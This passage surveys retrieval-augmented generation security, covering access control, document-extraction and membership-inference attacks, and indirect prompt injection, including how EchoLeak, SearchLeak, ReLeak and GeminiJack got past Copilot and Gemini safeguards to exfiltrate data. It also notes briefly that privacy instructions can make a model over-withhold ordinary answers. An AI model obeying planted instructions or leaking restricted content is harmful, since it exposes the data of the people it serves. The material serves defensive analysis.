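An assistant that searches repeatedly needs the check on every search. *Retrieval Pivot*, a system described in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), repeats the check each time the software follows a link from one item to the next. According to the survey, such controls commonly reduce usefulness, speed or search quality to some extent.

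### Keeping customers and purposes apart

Separate indexes are easier to justify when several organisations share one system. A company that hosts support chatbots for two rival pump makers could keep all their chunks in one database, label each chunk by customer, and filter on the label. If a programmer forgets the filter in one place, one rival's chatbot can quote the other's tickets. With a separate index for each customer, a search that omits the filter still finds only that customer's chunks. Inside a company, separate indexes take extra space because roles overlap and shared chunks are stored more than once, but rival customers share no confidential chunks, so their indexes duplicate almost nothing.

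The Datenschutzkonferenz recommends this kind of separation inside organisations too, for example between departments that work on different files. It also advises restricting access by purpose, which ordinary permissions do not cover. Data-protection law allows an organisation to use personal data only for particular purposes, and one employee's work may involve several. A manager at the pump firm might handle sick leave and also plan a training course. The German authorities recommend that the system give her a different role for each task before she asks her question, so that her search about training does not return medical notes. They also advise checking, while preparing the documents, whether a file that mixes purposes needs splitting.

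### Asking the model to keep a secret

Instructing the model is the easiest method to set up, and it could let a customer learn that a delivery will be late without learning that the supplier is bankrupt. A filter can't do this because it either passes or blocks a whole chunk. However, the model already has the forbidden text, so the firm depends on it to withhold the right details every time.

In tests, language models made frequent errors when enforcing access rules. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) trained small models to decide whether a person in a given job should get an answer. Three of them granted 18%, 26% and 28% of the requests they should have refused, though the last figure varied widely between runs. *ARBITER* (2025) used larger, general-purpose models to check questions, retrieved documents and answers. It enforced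 the rules correctly 85% of the time, which its developers did not consider good enough to deploy. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) cites a benchmark on which GPT-4.1, a strong model at the time, struggled when several access rules interacted.

Current models are much more capable and probably make fewer of these mistakes. Training also helps. *Contextual Candour* (October 2026) rewarded models for matching the detail of an answer to the asker's access rights and penalised them for leaks. The trained models leaked substantially less than models that were only given instructions. However, the test data was synthetic or adapted, and other language models judged the results.

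Bhatt and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, object to the whole approach. Instructions and output filters work only with some probability, they argue, whereas a permission check gives the same result every time. A low error rate does not remove the problem in a busy system. If a model wrongly answers one forbidden request in 100, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one leak in 100 such requests is

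$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 0.63$$

Their argument is sound as long as the permissions are correct. A permission check would have shown Brenda the restructuring file every time, while a model with sensible instructions might have withheld it because its name included "Don't Share". It is therefore worth adding a model check after the permission filter, but not replacing the filter with one.

### What an empty answer gives away

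A system can withhold a document and still reveal that it exists. The Office365ITPros article describes a test its writer ran after the February fault. He sent a message labelled "Confidential" about an invented "Project Bunny", then asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content because it was sensitive. He had written the message himself, but at the pump firm, the same reply to an employee who had only heard the word "Heron" would confirm that Heron was real and secret.

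Even a file name or search preview can reveal restricted information. In one of Microsoft's tests, the user did not belong to any group allowed into a restricted site, but Claude still reported finding the file and gave a high-level summary based on the search results.

A short list of results can be a clue even when the assistant mentions no restrictions. If the system filters after the search and does not fetch replacements, every missing result stands for a forbidden chunk that ranked in the top ten. How much an empty list reveals depends on the asker's normal access. The contractor, who may read 5% of the store, gets nothing so often that she learns little from it. A senior manager who may read 90% would, under the same assumption of independence, get nothing by chance once in ten billion searches:

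$$(1-0.9)^{10}=10^{-10}$$

If his search for "Heron" returns nothing when his other searches return nine or ten results, he can be nearly certain that the firm is hiding a group of documents on the subject. Someone can map a store by repeating this test with many words, which is one of the methods covered in the next section.

Filtering before the search avoids this clue, because the manager always gets ten chunks that he is allowed to read. The firm can also have the assistant give the same reply, that it found nothing it could use, whether the documents are forbidden or do not exist. Honest users then cannot tell whether to stop looking or to ask a colleague for access.

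## Recovering documents by questioning the chatbot

A permission filter limits which chunks a person may see, but not how many. Anyone on the pump firm's website can ask about any of the 42,000 manual and ticket chunks, though the firm expects each visitor to see only a handful. A competitor who collected all 30,000 ticket chunks would have a history of the faults customers reported, along with many of the customers' names.

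In an extraction attack, someone asks a chatbot a series of questions designed to make it output the contents of its document store. The attacker needs access only to the chat window.

### Two jobs for every question

An extraction question has to make the retriever pick chunks that the attacker has not yet seen, and make the language model reveal those chunks instead of only using them to write an answer. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good and The Bad*, therefore built each question from some text to steer the search and an instruction to repeat what the search found. They sent 250 such questions to a chatbot that ran on GPT-3.5 and searched 500,000 Enron emails. The retriever returned two emails per question, or at most 500 different emails in total. It returned 452 different emails, and the chatbot's answers contained 122 distinct word-for-word excerpts.

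The steering text in that test was random text from the web, but an attacker can also choose it to target particular information. When the same researchers asked about specific diseases, 250 questions to a store of medical consultations yielded 148 consultations about those diseases.

The steering text and the instruction interfere with each other. The retriever embeds the whole message, so a long instruction makes the embeddings of different questions similar, and they tend to retrieve documents from the same part of the store. Zeng and colleagues found that their longest instruction retrieved fewer documents, while a very short one retrieved more but extracted less of their text.

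Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LeakDojo*, tested six attacks on 14 language models and found that the two jobs contribute almost independently. The result is close to a simple product:

$$\text{leakage}\approx\text{coverage}\times\text{trigger rate}$$

Coverage is the number of distinct chunks retrieved, divided by the most that the questions could have retrieved (*k* times the number of questions). Leakage is the number of distinct chunks that appear in the answers, divided by the same maximum. The trigger rate is the share of questions that get the model to reproduce retrieved text. One attack on a store of Enron emails, with GPT-5.1 as the language model, had 85.7% coverage and a 99.0% trigger rate. Its leakage was 83.2%, close to the product of the two, 84.8%. Another attack on the same model and store had 57.6% coverage but only a 4.0% trigger rate, and its leakage was 3.3%.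 A defence that brings either coverage or the trigger rate close to zero should therefore stop most of the leakage.

### Choosing the next question

The simplest attackers send random text, hoping to retrieve chunks from different parts of the store. This takes no preparation, but the queries keep retrieving the same popular chunks.

Other attackers optimise the question in embedding space. They run an embedding model on their own computer and adjust the wording until the question's embedding is far from those of the chunks they already have. The result is often gibberish, but a plain top-*k* search still returns the chunks nearest to it. However, the attacker's embedding model may not match the store's, and in the 2026 benchmark by Qi and colleagues, one such attack, DGEA, did much worse when the two models differed.

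A newer method works better despite the mismatch. In *SNAPRAG*, Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues (2026) form questions by changing some of the words in chunks they have already recovered, so that each question stays near the store's subject but moves away from known text. They attacked five chatbots, each with a store of 1,000 documents and an embedding model different from the attackers', and recovered half of each store with 208 to 997 questions. A document counted as recovered if the attackers' copy shared enough words with it in the same order. All five chatbots ran on small language models, with at most 8 billion parameters.

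Adaptive attackers use earlier answers to decide what to ask next. They may guess at the text before or after a recovered chunk, or ask about its keywords. They can also work out roughly which subjects the store covers by searching for many words and noting which ones return unusually little, as with "Heron". *ALDEN* (Lyu, He and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the mix of topics from the answers and gradually shifts its questions towards topics it has asked little about. With 250 questions to a medical store, it extracted 574 distinct chunks, compared with 445 for the best earlier method. That test used Llama 2, a language model from 2023.

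The hardest attack questions to recognise are ordinary ones that don't tell the chatbot to repeat anything. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Connect the Dots*, built an attacker that records each answer as a map of things and the relations between them, then looks for gaps. At the pump firm, it might learn the cause and the repair for two alarms, but only the cause for a third. It would then ask how to repair the fault behind the third alarm, as a technician would.

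Yao and colleagues also proved how well such a strategy could do in principle. Suppose an attacker always picks the question with the highest expected number of new documents. On average, this attacker will cover at least

$$1-\frac{1}{e}\approx 63\%$$

of what the best possible strategy would cover with the same number of questions. A real attacker can't calculate that expected number without seeing the store, so the researchers' software estimates it from how much recent answers have added to the map.

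Within 1,000 questions, the researchers got the retriever to pick an average of 66.8% of the store's documents. The chatbot answered in its own words, so the attacker did not necessarily have two-thirds of the text. For many purposes, though, the exact wording is unimportant. A rival support service, for example, could be useful without giving identical answers. When the researchers loaded the recovered material into their own chatbot, its answers scored up to 0.699 for similarity to the original chatbot's.

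A chatbot's ordinary answers mix content from its document store with what the model learned in training, so an attacker must work out which sentences came from the store. *Fine-Grained Privacy Extraction from Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems by Exploiting Knowledge Asymmetry* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this by comparing the chatbot's answer with the answer a language model without the store gives to the same question. General advice tends to appear in both answers, while a particular patient's symptoms appear only in the chatbot's. A classifier trained on such differences identified the sentences from the store with over 90% accuracy when the store covered one subject and 80% when it covered several.

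### Six attacks under the same conditions

The results so far are hard to compare because each team used its own stores, models and measures. Qi and colleagues ran six attacks on the same four stores (medical consultations, Enron emails, Harry Potter and Pokémon), with 200 questions per attack. They measured the search separately from the answer. For the search, they defined retrieval effectiveness as

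$$\text{retrieval effectiveness}=\frac{\text{distinct target items retrieved}}{\text{all items retrieved, counting repeats}}$$

An attacker who would accept any content targets the whole store. The table gives averages over the four stores. Its fourth column converts the percentages into chunks, assuming that the retriever returned three chunks per question, or 600 in all. That assumption fits the published figures.

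| Attack | How it chooses the next question | No defence | Distinct chunks out of 600 | With a similarity threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandText | Random sentences written by a language model | 11.7% | 70 | 6.0% |
| RandToken | Random strings of word fragments | 20.3% | 122 | 11.2% |
| IKEA | Ordinary-looking questions on related topics | 24.5% | 147 | 31.3% |
| CopyBreak | Alternates between new topics and text next to recovered chunks | 26.5% | 159 | 22.4% |
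| RandEmb | Text tuned to resemble random Wikipedia sentences in embedding space | 56.9% | 341 | 28.7% |
| DGEA | Text tuned to lie far from everything recovered | 60.9% | 365 | 24.0% |

DGEA's 60.9% measures how rarely its questions fetched the same chunk twice, not the share of the store it recovered. At the pump firm, 200 questions that fetched 365 different chunks would cover 0.9% of the 42,000 that the public chatbot searches. If those chunks were a fair sample of the store, about 260 would come from tickets. At that rate, fetching all 42,000 would take about 23,000 questions, and in practice more, because unseen chunks become harder to find. The stores that Coşğun and colleagues emptied so quickly were small by comparison, at 1,000 documents each.

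Some of the repetition is easy to avoid. When Qi and colleagues made each attack's new questions differ from its earlier ones, as well as from the chunks it had recovered, DGEA's figure rose to 67.2% and RandEmb's to 71.8%.

The last column contains a puzzle. A similarity threshold discards any chunk that matches the question too weakly, even if it is among the top *k*. It cut DGEA's figure to 24.0%, but IKEA's rose from 24.5% to 31.3%. For a fixed list of questions, a threshold can only remove chunks. The ratio can still rise, because removing chunks also shrinks the denominator. Suppose that the threshold removes 200 of IKEA's 600 retrieved chunks, and that 22 of its 147 distinct chunks disappear with them:

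$$\frac{147}{600}=24.5\%,\qquad \frac{125}{400}\approx 31.3\%$$

IKEA would look more effective while reaching 22 fewer chunks.

The benchmark's other results suggest a different explanation. Qi and colleagues also tested Chinese and Vietnamese medical data, and there every retrieval percentage corresponds to a whole number of chunks out of 600, even with the threshold on. They may therefore have divided by 600 throughout. In that case, IKEA reached more distinct chunks with the threshold than without it, about 188 compared with 147. This is possible because IKEA drops topics that produce poor answers, so a threshold that returns nothing for a bad question could steer it towards better ones. The increase could also be chance, since IKEA's figure fell slightly with the threshold in both the Chinese and the Vietnamese tests. Either way, the threshold gave little protection against questions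 that resemble real ones.

### What four defences stop

Qi and colleagues tested the threshold and three other defences. The first in the pipeline is query screening, in which a language model reads each question and rejects it if it seems designed to extract documents. This blocked most questions from the five attacks that use explicit instructions to copy the chatbot's sources, but failed against IKEA, which uses no such instructions.

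Screening tools differ in how many extraction attempts they catch and how many genuine questions they flag. Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gave GPT-4o examples of normal and suspicious questions and had it classify questions in the style of three earlier extraction attacks. It caught between 93% and 100% of them and flagged almost no ordinary questions. A commercial filter, Lakera Guard, caught 13%, 58% and 100% of the same three kinds. It also flagged 12.6% of genuine questions to a medical chatbot, which would go unanswered if a hospital used the filter to block questions.

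General safety filters are a poor substitute for a screener built for this purpose. Coşğun and colleagues used Llama Guard, a model that checks text for unsafe content, to screen both the questions sent to their five chatbots and the answers. It blocked between 1% and 41% of these questions and answers, depending on the chatbot, but the researchers still recovered between 50.7% and 96.3% of each store.

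The similarity threshold works best against gibberish queries. In the medical store, similarity scores clustered around 0.2 for DGEA and RandEmb and around 0.4 for IKEA and CopyBreak, so a threshold of 0.3 separates them fairly well. Raising it to 0.5 or 0.7 stopped nearly every attack, but the search also missed far more of the passages that honest users needed. A real question, such as a nurse's "it keeps beeping", may not closely resemble any page of the manual.

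Summarising leaves the search unchanged but requires the chatbot to condense the retrieved passages into the minimum that answers the question. If a gibberish question has no relevant answer, the summary should be empty. Summarising cut the overlap between DGEA's answers and the retrieved text from 99% to 13% on the Vietnamese data and from 53% to 21% on the Chinese data. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (2026) cites an earlier finding that summarising halved extraction success, while re-ranking the retrieved passages hardly helped.

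A summary can still contain the information the attacker wants. If someone asks whom to call about a fault at a particular hospital, a good summary of the ticket includes the telephone number. Summaries also lose exact wording, which matters in a manual. A technician who asks how to reset a pump needs every step, with the warnings in the right place.

The last defence is an instruction to the chatbot not to reveal raw or private information from the documents. It reduced copying in most of the attacks but had less effect on IKEA, whose questions rarely lead to answers that look sensitive. Like instructions to enforce access rights, this one can fail, and it may also make the model withhold too much. For example, the model might refuse to answer the question about the alarm because the ticket contains the other nurse's telephone number, instead of answering without the number.

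IKEA gets past most of these defences, but the material it extracts is of lower quality. Its answers had almost no word-for-word overlap with the retrieved text, 0.2% on the Chinese data and 2.0% on the Vietnamese. For the pump firm, the defences are therefore more useful for protecting the text of a licensed standard than the fact that a valve fails in the cold.

How the firm stores its documents also affects how much they leak. Some systems break documents into graph triplets, short statements of the form "thing, relation, thing", such as "pump 12, failed at, Hillside Hospital". Qi and colleagues compared triplets with whole documents and fixed-length chunks by measuring how many key private facts were retrieved per token (a word or part of a word). Triplets leaked the most per token because they leave out filler words. Fixed-length chunks leaked the least because they cut facts in half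 and repeat text where they overlap. This is a reason to protect a graph store more carefully, but it doesn't prove that a graph store leaks more per question, because a few triplets contain far fewer tokens than a few pages.

### Newer models, familiar texts and live products

Qi and colleagues' benchmark used GPT-4o, its smaller version and two small open models, all now old. Zhang and colleagues tested more recent models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, and averaged their results over systems with and without common additions such as re-ranking. The newer models were not safer. With 200 questions to a store of Enron emails, the best attack extracted 88.3% of the possible maximum from Gemini 3 Flash and 83.2% from GPT-5.1. If the retriever returned three chunks per question, 88.3% would be about 530 chunks.

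Models that followed instructions better tended to leak more, which makes sense because the attack is itself an instruction. Yet the same attack extracted only 6.8% from DeepSeek-V3, while a different one extracted 64.4%. A firm that tests its chatbot with only one attack could easily overestimate how secure it is.

IKEA's ordinary-looking questions were much less productive on the newer models tested, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.1, where they extracted between 7% and 30% of the maximum, depending on the store. Later models have replaced both, and training could have made them more or less likely to repeat their sources.

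The choice of test documents probably inflates some of these figures. Enron's emails and the Harry Potter books are widely available online, and a model that has memorised a text can reproduce it more easily. *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), by a different team from the benchmark's, tested this with three sizes of Llama 2. It measured how closely the answers matched the retrieved text on a scale from 0 to 100. The answers scored between 93 and 95 for Harry Potter, and between 80 and 90 for Wikipedia articles written after the models' training. Memorisation helped, but the models also copied most of the text they had never seen, so the pump firm can't rely on obscurity to protect its tickets.

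Few researchers have attacked products in actual use. The same 2024 study tested 25 randomly chosen custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that people set up with their own files and instructions. All 25 leaked content from their files within two questions. The researchers then loaded their own documents into custom GPTs and asked each one 100 questions. They recovered 41% of a 77,000-word book (about 32,000 words) and 3% of a 1,569,000-word collection (about 47,000 words). These tests date from March 2024, and OpenAI has since changed its models and safeguards.

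### Checking for a single document

Someone who already has a document may want to know only whether the chatbot's store contains it. Working this out from the chatbot's answers is called membership inference. It can reveal sensitive information even if no text leaks. Suppose an addiction clinic's chatbot searches patient files. If an employer has a copy of a worker's referral letter and finds that the letter is in the store, the employer learns that the worker is a patient there.

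Arzanipour and colleagues define the risk as a guessing game. A referee tosses a coin to decide whether to pick a document that is in the store or one that is not. The attacker sees the document, asks the chatbot a question, reads the answer and guesses which it was. Pure guessing succeeds half the time, so the store protects membership if, for every document,

$$\left|\Pr[\text{correct guess}]-\tfrac{1}{2}\right|\le\delta$$

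where δ is negligibly small. Differential privacy, which a later section covers, is a way to guarantee a limit of this kind.

Naseh and colleagues developed one of the strongest attacks. A language model reads the attacker's copy of the document and writes 30 natural questions that are hard to answer without it. If the chatbot answers enough of them correctly, the attacker concludes that the document is in the store. The attacker sets this threshold beforehand by trying the method on similar documents known to be absent. Testing one document costs less than two cents.

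Such a test is measured by its true-positive rate, the share of documents in the store that it correctly identifies, and its false-positive rate, the share of absent documents that it wrongly reports as present. With Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, the attack had a true-positive rate of 89.7% at a false-positive rate of 1%, while the best earlier method reached 26.5%. This improvement was larger than the average across the experiments, which was about twofold.

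Researchers insist on a low false-positive rate because most candidates are usually absent. Imagine that an attacker tests 10,000 people's letters and that 100 of them are in the clinic's store. At the rates above, the test finds about 90 of the 100 but also wrongly reports 1% of the other 9,900, which is 99 people. Only

$$\frac{90}{90+99}\approx 48\%$$

of the people it reports are patients. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the share would be about 8%. The employer who suspects one particular worker is in a stronger position. If the employer thought beforehand that the chances were even, a positive result would raise them to about 99%.

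Screening does little against this attack because each question is harmless. The GPT-4o classifier flagged 1.2% of the questions. Lakera Guard flagged 5.0%, less than half its rate for genuine medical questions.

Chen and colleagues object that membership inference requires an exact copy of the document, which outsiders seldom have for private files. This rules out most strangers, but not employers, former partners, insurers or anyone else who has received the letter. A publisher would also have a copy of its own standard, and could use the method to check whether the pump firm's public chatbot draws on it under the firm's licence. The method also fails when the language model can answer the questions without the document, which Naseh and colleagues found happens often. It should therefore work better on a patient's letter than on a well-known technical standard.

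### Long conversations and repeated visits

Most of these studies count questions but include little analysis of the conversation around them. A chatbot usually passes earlier messages back to the model with each new question, which can weaken its protections. In *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy*, Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua (2026) held ten-turn conversations with three older models whose training data included Enron's emails. When the models could see the whole conversation, they disclosed 3.6 to 4.9 times as many real contact details as when the researchers cleared the history before every turn. When the models could see just one previous turn, they disclosed almost as many as with the whole conversation.

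Those details came from the models' training. The store held only Wikipedia text, and the researchers had checked that the text contained none of the details. The experiment therefore does not measure leakage from a store, but it is a reason to test chatbots with whole conversations as well as single questions. Clearing the history would not undo an extraction attack, because the attacker has saved the answers.

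Extraction takes many questions, so a firm could limit how many each person may ask. There seem to be no published tests of rate limits against these attacks. If the pump firm allowed each user 20 questions a day, one user would need more than three years to ask DGEA's 23,000 questions, but an attacker with 100 accounts would need only 12 days. The firm's public chatbot has no accounts, so the firm would have to identify visitors by their browser or network address, which an attacker can change.

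Monitoring across sessions also appears to be untested. It could catch attacks that screening misses, because a series of ordinary questions is unusual only as a whole. The retriever's log records which chunks each visitor has received. A nurse with one faulty pump might receive 15 chunks, nearly all about that model, while an attacker would receive hundreds, covering every product. A hospital technician who looks after many kinds of pump would fall in between, and the firm would have to decide how many such customers it is willing to question. Neither measure would catch the employer with the referral letter, because 30 questions about one patient fit into two days' allowance.

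## Hidden instructions in retrieved documents

An attacker whose account can't read anything of interest gains little from an extraction attack. But they may still be able to add text to the document store and wait for someone with better access to ask a question.

Suppose an outsider files a support ticket with the pump firm about a sticking valve. Below the complaint, the outsider adds an instruction for the firm's AI system to include details of the valve designs in its answer, in a form that sends them to an outside server. Weeks later, an engineer asks the staff assistant why valves stick. The retriever returns the ticket and two design notes, since all three are about sticking valves. The permission filter lets all three through because the engineer is allowed to read them. If the model then follows the planted instruction, the contents of the notes leave the firm.

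In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a document or message, and a model follows them when it retrieves the text. It is "indirect" because the attacker is not the person using the chatbot. Microsoft (2025) describes it as one of the most widely used techniques in the AI vulnerabilities reported to the company. Planted text can also make a chatbot give false answers, which a later section covers.

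### Why a model obeys a document

Because the prompt is a single stream of text, the operator can only label which parts are instructions and which are retrieved chunks. The labels are text too, and nothing forces the model to follow them, so it may follow instructions hidden in a retrieved document. Microsoft considers this risk inherent in how these models work. An attacker can put the instructions in a plain text file. They can also be hidden from human readers, for example in white type on a white page.

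*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) calls the result an "LLM scope violation". A stranger who emails an employee has no right to see the employee's files, but the model reads the email and the files together, using the employee's access rights. The stranger's text can therefore influence what the model does with the files.

The attack works only if the retriever picks the planted text, but in a shared store the attacker can afford to wait. Imagine that the pump firm's staff ask 1,000 questions a day, and that the hostile ticket ranks high enough for only one question in 10,000. Over 30 working days, the chance that at least one employee's question retrieves it is

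$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{30{,}000}\approx 0.95$$

### Three conditions for a leak

A leak of this kind requires three conditions to hold together:

- The assistant can read private data.
- The assistant also reads text that outsiders can write.
- Something the assistant produces can reach the attacker.

The last condition can be met even though the assistant shows its answer only to the employee who asked, because a web address can contain data. If an answer includes an image stored on the attacker's server, the employee's browser requests the image automatically, and the request delivers whatever the model wrote into the address. A link works the same way if the employee clicks it. An assistant with tools might also send the data in a message or write it to a public website. Microsoft adds that an outsider who can observe whether the assistant used a certain tool can learn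 one bit of information, a yes or a no.

The attack works only if all three conditions hold. The pump firm's public chatbot reads outsiders' tickets, which contain customers' telephone numbers. But if the chatbot has no tools and its answers appear as plain text, without images or working links, there is no obvious way for a planted ticket to make it send the numbers to the attacker. An AI assistant for office work usually meets all three conditions, since employees want it to search their mail, much of which comes from outside.

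### The Copilot cases

In June 2025 Aim Labs, the research team at the security company Aim Security, disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The attacker only had to send an employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email and follow its instructions. Security researchers call this kind of attack "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to click on anything. The attack could expose everything in the model's prompt, including the conversation so far and any material Copilot had fetched from mail, stored files or Teams chats.

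Copilot had several protections, and the attack got past all of them. Ravia explains that a classifier meant to catch injected instructions missed the email because it read like a message to a human colleague. Copilot removed outside links from its answers but did not recognise some ways of writing them. The browser loaded images only from approved addresses, but one approved Microsoft service would fetch content from elsewhere. The attacker could also make Copilot leave the email out of its list of sources, so the employee would have had little reason to suspect anything.

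SearchLeak, an attack that the security company Varonis described in June 2026, required the victim to click once on a link to a genuine Microsoft address. The link contained the instructions, so this was not strictly an indirect injection, but the data left in much the same way. Taler (2026) reports in *SearchLeak* that an attacker could reach emails, security codes, meeting details and any files the victim could open, including salary data and acquisition plans. The published demonstration took the title of an email. Copilot neutralised unsafe images only after it had finished writing the answer, when the browser had already requested them. The request went to Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which was an approved address and passed the request on to the attacker's server.

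Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) reports that Varonis called the flaw critical, while Microsoft scored it 6.5 out of 10 because the victim had to click. The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, assuming the victim did not have to do anything. By Varonis's own description, the victim did have to click, though it is not hard to persuade one employee in a large company to click on a genuine Microsoft link.

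Varonis also found CoSnitch, a chain of flaws in Copilot, and published it in August 2026. Its researchers kept asking Copilot why it refused their requests, and learned from its explanations how the protections worked. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that one click on a link could expose what the victim had told Copilot. If the victim had connected Gmail, Google Drive or a calendar, the click could also expose stored files, appointments and passwords in emails. More importantly for document stores, a web page that Copilot summarised could plant the attacker's instructions in Copilot's permanent memory, where they would remain after a password change.

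On 3 December 2026 Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, disclosed three more zero-click flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Simonovich works with the team that found EchoLeak, now called Cato AI Labs after the network-security company Cato Networks bought Aim. As Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, describes them, all three began with an unread email and an ordinary work question, and all three could send out confidential work data. They differed in how the data got out:

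- Copilot put the data into an image address, which Bing then fetched.
- Copilot saved a document containing a link, and Microsoft's background software followed the link.
- Copilot ran code that contacted an outside server, from an enclosed environment that was supposed to have no network access.

Cleaning up the answer on the screen is not enough, because data can leave by another route, as it did in the cases of the saved document and the code.

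### The same weakness at Google

Google's Gemini Enterprise, a rival set of workplace assistants, had a similar flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* reports that researchers at Noma Security, who named the flaw GeminiJack, discovered it in June 2025 and told Google the same day. An attacker could plant instructions in a shared document, a calendar invitation or an email. SC Media's *Google addresses 'GeminiJack' exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* reports that an employee's routine search would then trigger the attack, which could have stolen emails, calendars and documents.

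Noma blamed "an architectural weakness" in how workplace AI systems handle information, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data*. Two vendors with different models and software had the same problem, so it is not unique to Microsoft. More attacks on Copilot have been published, but that may only be because more researchers have studied it.

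| Flaw | Found by | What the user had to do | Fixed | Known real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Aim Labs | Ask Copilot a question | By 13 June 2025 | None |
| GeminiJack | Noma Security | Run a search | By December 2025 | None |
| SearchLeak | Varonis | Click a link | By 16 June 2026 | Varonis does not discuss it |
| CoSnitch | Varonis | Click a link | Mid-August 2026 | None |
| ReLeak (three flaws) | Cato AI Labs | Ask Copilot a question | 17 September, 11 November and 15 November 2026 | None |

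The EchoLeak date comes from *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* (Abdullahi, 2025). Some fixes took months. Microsoft fixed CoSnitch about eight months after Varonis reported it in December 2025. Cato reported the ReLeak flaws between 29 July and 20 August, so Microsoft took four to seven weeks to close the code route and about 12 to 16 weeks to close the other two.

No victims are known, so OECD's *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025) classes GeminiJack as a hazard, not an incident. This is only limited reassurance, because the attacks left few signs for a victim to notice. Some of the stolen data would have travelled through Microsoft's services, where a customer's security team has little reason to look for theft. The companies that found these flaws sell security products and benefit from the publicity, but Microsoft and Google confirmed the flaws by fixing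 them.

### Detecting and marking suspicious text

Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which rule out a particular attack. Detection is probabilistic, and Microsoft's tool for it, Prompt Shields, is a classifier trained on known injection techniques. An application can use it to block suspicious text before the model acts on it. Detection is difficult because ordinary business documents are full of instructions, such as "Send me the latest figures" in an email. Ravia also notes that good examples of real injections for training a classifier are scarce.

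A stricter classifier also blocks more harmless text. If one wrongly flagged 1% of the pump firm's 30,000 ticket chunks, the support chatbot would lose 300 of them, including some that contain the only record of a repair. Attackers can keep rewording their messages. More than 800 people took part in a public contest Microsoft held to test such defences, and the published data contains over 370,000 prompts.

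Another approach is to make the boundary between trusted and untrusted text clearer to the model. Microsoft's Spotlighting technique puts markers around the untrusted text, inserts a special character between its words, or converts it into a simple code that the model can read. The standing instructions tell the model not to obey anything in the marked text, but the model can still fail to comply.

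Information-flow control uses software outside the model to record where each piece of content came from and stop untrusted content from influencing sensitive actions, so it does not rely on the model to resist hidden instructions. In the pump firm's assistant, such software could refuse to send any message once a customer's ticket had entered the prompt. That would also block an engineer's legitimate request to forward the ticket to a colleague. Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* acknowledges that layered defences can cause delays, false alarms and extra complexity, but does not quantify them.

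### Closing the way out

Controls on outbound channels apply even when an injection has manipulated the model's output. If the software never loads images from outside addresses, an image link in the model's answer cannot send data out that way. After the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a leak through images, Microsoft blocked that method, and it has taken similar steps against some untrusted links.

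Blocking the routes by which data can leave works only if every route is covered, and each new feature can add another. In the Copilot cases, researchers found routes through an unrecognised link format, a clean-up step that ran too late, a saved document and a code-execution environment that leaked data. A list of approved addresses fails if any approved service will fetch other addresses on request, and Taler advises security teams to look for such services.

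The pump firm has an easier job than Microsoft here because it can limit its own chatbots to plain text and give them no tools, though users would lose clickable sources and diagrams. Microsoft sells an assistant that is supposed to create documents and run code, so it cannot simply remove those features.

Asking the user for confirmation works best for visible actions. Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, but the user has to approve and send it, so an attentive user can notice a design detail that does not belong in it. Confirmation does not stop the browser from loading an image by itself, and users who must approve many routine steps may stop reading the requests.

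### Limiting what one request may read

A successful injection can leak only what the assistant reads. If the pump firm's assistant searches once and retrieves three chunks, one of them from a ticket containing planted instructions, the injection can expose at most the other two chunks and the conversation. An assistant that runs its own searches is riskier because the planted instructions can direct it to search for more.

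Bhatt and colleagues propose checking permissions for everyone who will receive the output, which would limit this far more. If the software treats the sender of an outside email as a possible recipient, a request that includes the email may use only documents the sender is allowed to see. The hostile email could then expose nothing that its sender couldn't already see. But the assistant would have to do without most internal documents, as with the buyer's draft reply to a supplier.

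Removing any of the conditions makes the assistant less useful. Without private data, it can only search public manuals. Without outsiders' text, it cannot help with customers' messages, and employees will copy outside text into internal documents anyway. A more practical compromise is to separate the conditions by request, so that one request can read outside mail but not internal files, and another can search the files but not read the mail. Users could not then get answers that need both.

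### Has enough improved?

According to Faisal, Cato's researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" in the year after EchoLeak. Their evidence was that an email could still hijack Copilot and that Microsoft's injection protections stopped none of the three ReLeak attacks. In August 2026, Lahav also reported in *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* that he had taken interactive control of a Copilot session through a malicious document.

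Microsoft said in 2025 that it aims to design its systems so that a successful injection does no harm to customers, rather than relying on blocking every one. It also advises other developers to expect some attacks to succeed. On that view, the overall design can still protect customers when a classifier misses a malicious email.

The ReLeak attacks count against the design even by this standard, because the later layers failed too. Microsoft says it looks for variants when it fixes a reported flaw. Yet SearchLeak, which Microsoft had fixed by mid-June 2026, used Bing to send data out, and so did the ReLeak flaw it fixed in mid-November. The two attacks may have used different parts of Bing, but an approved service that fetches outside addresses was a known danger by then. Cato's criticism therefore seems fair, although Cato sells a competing remedy.

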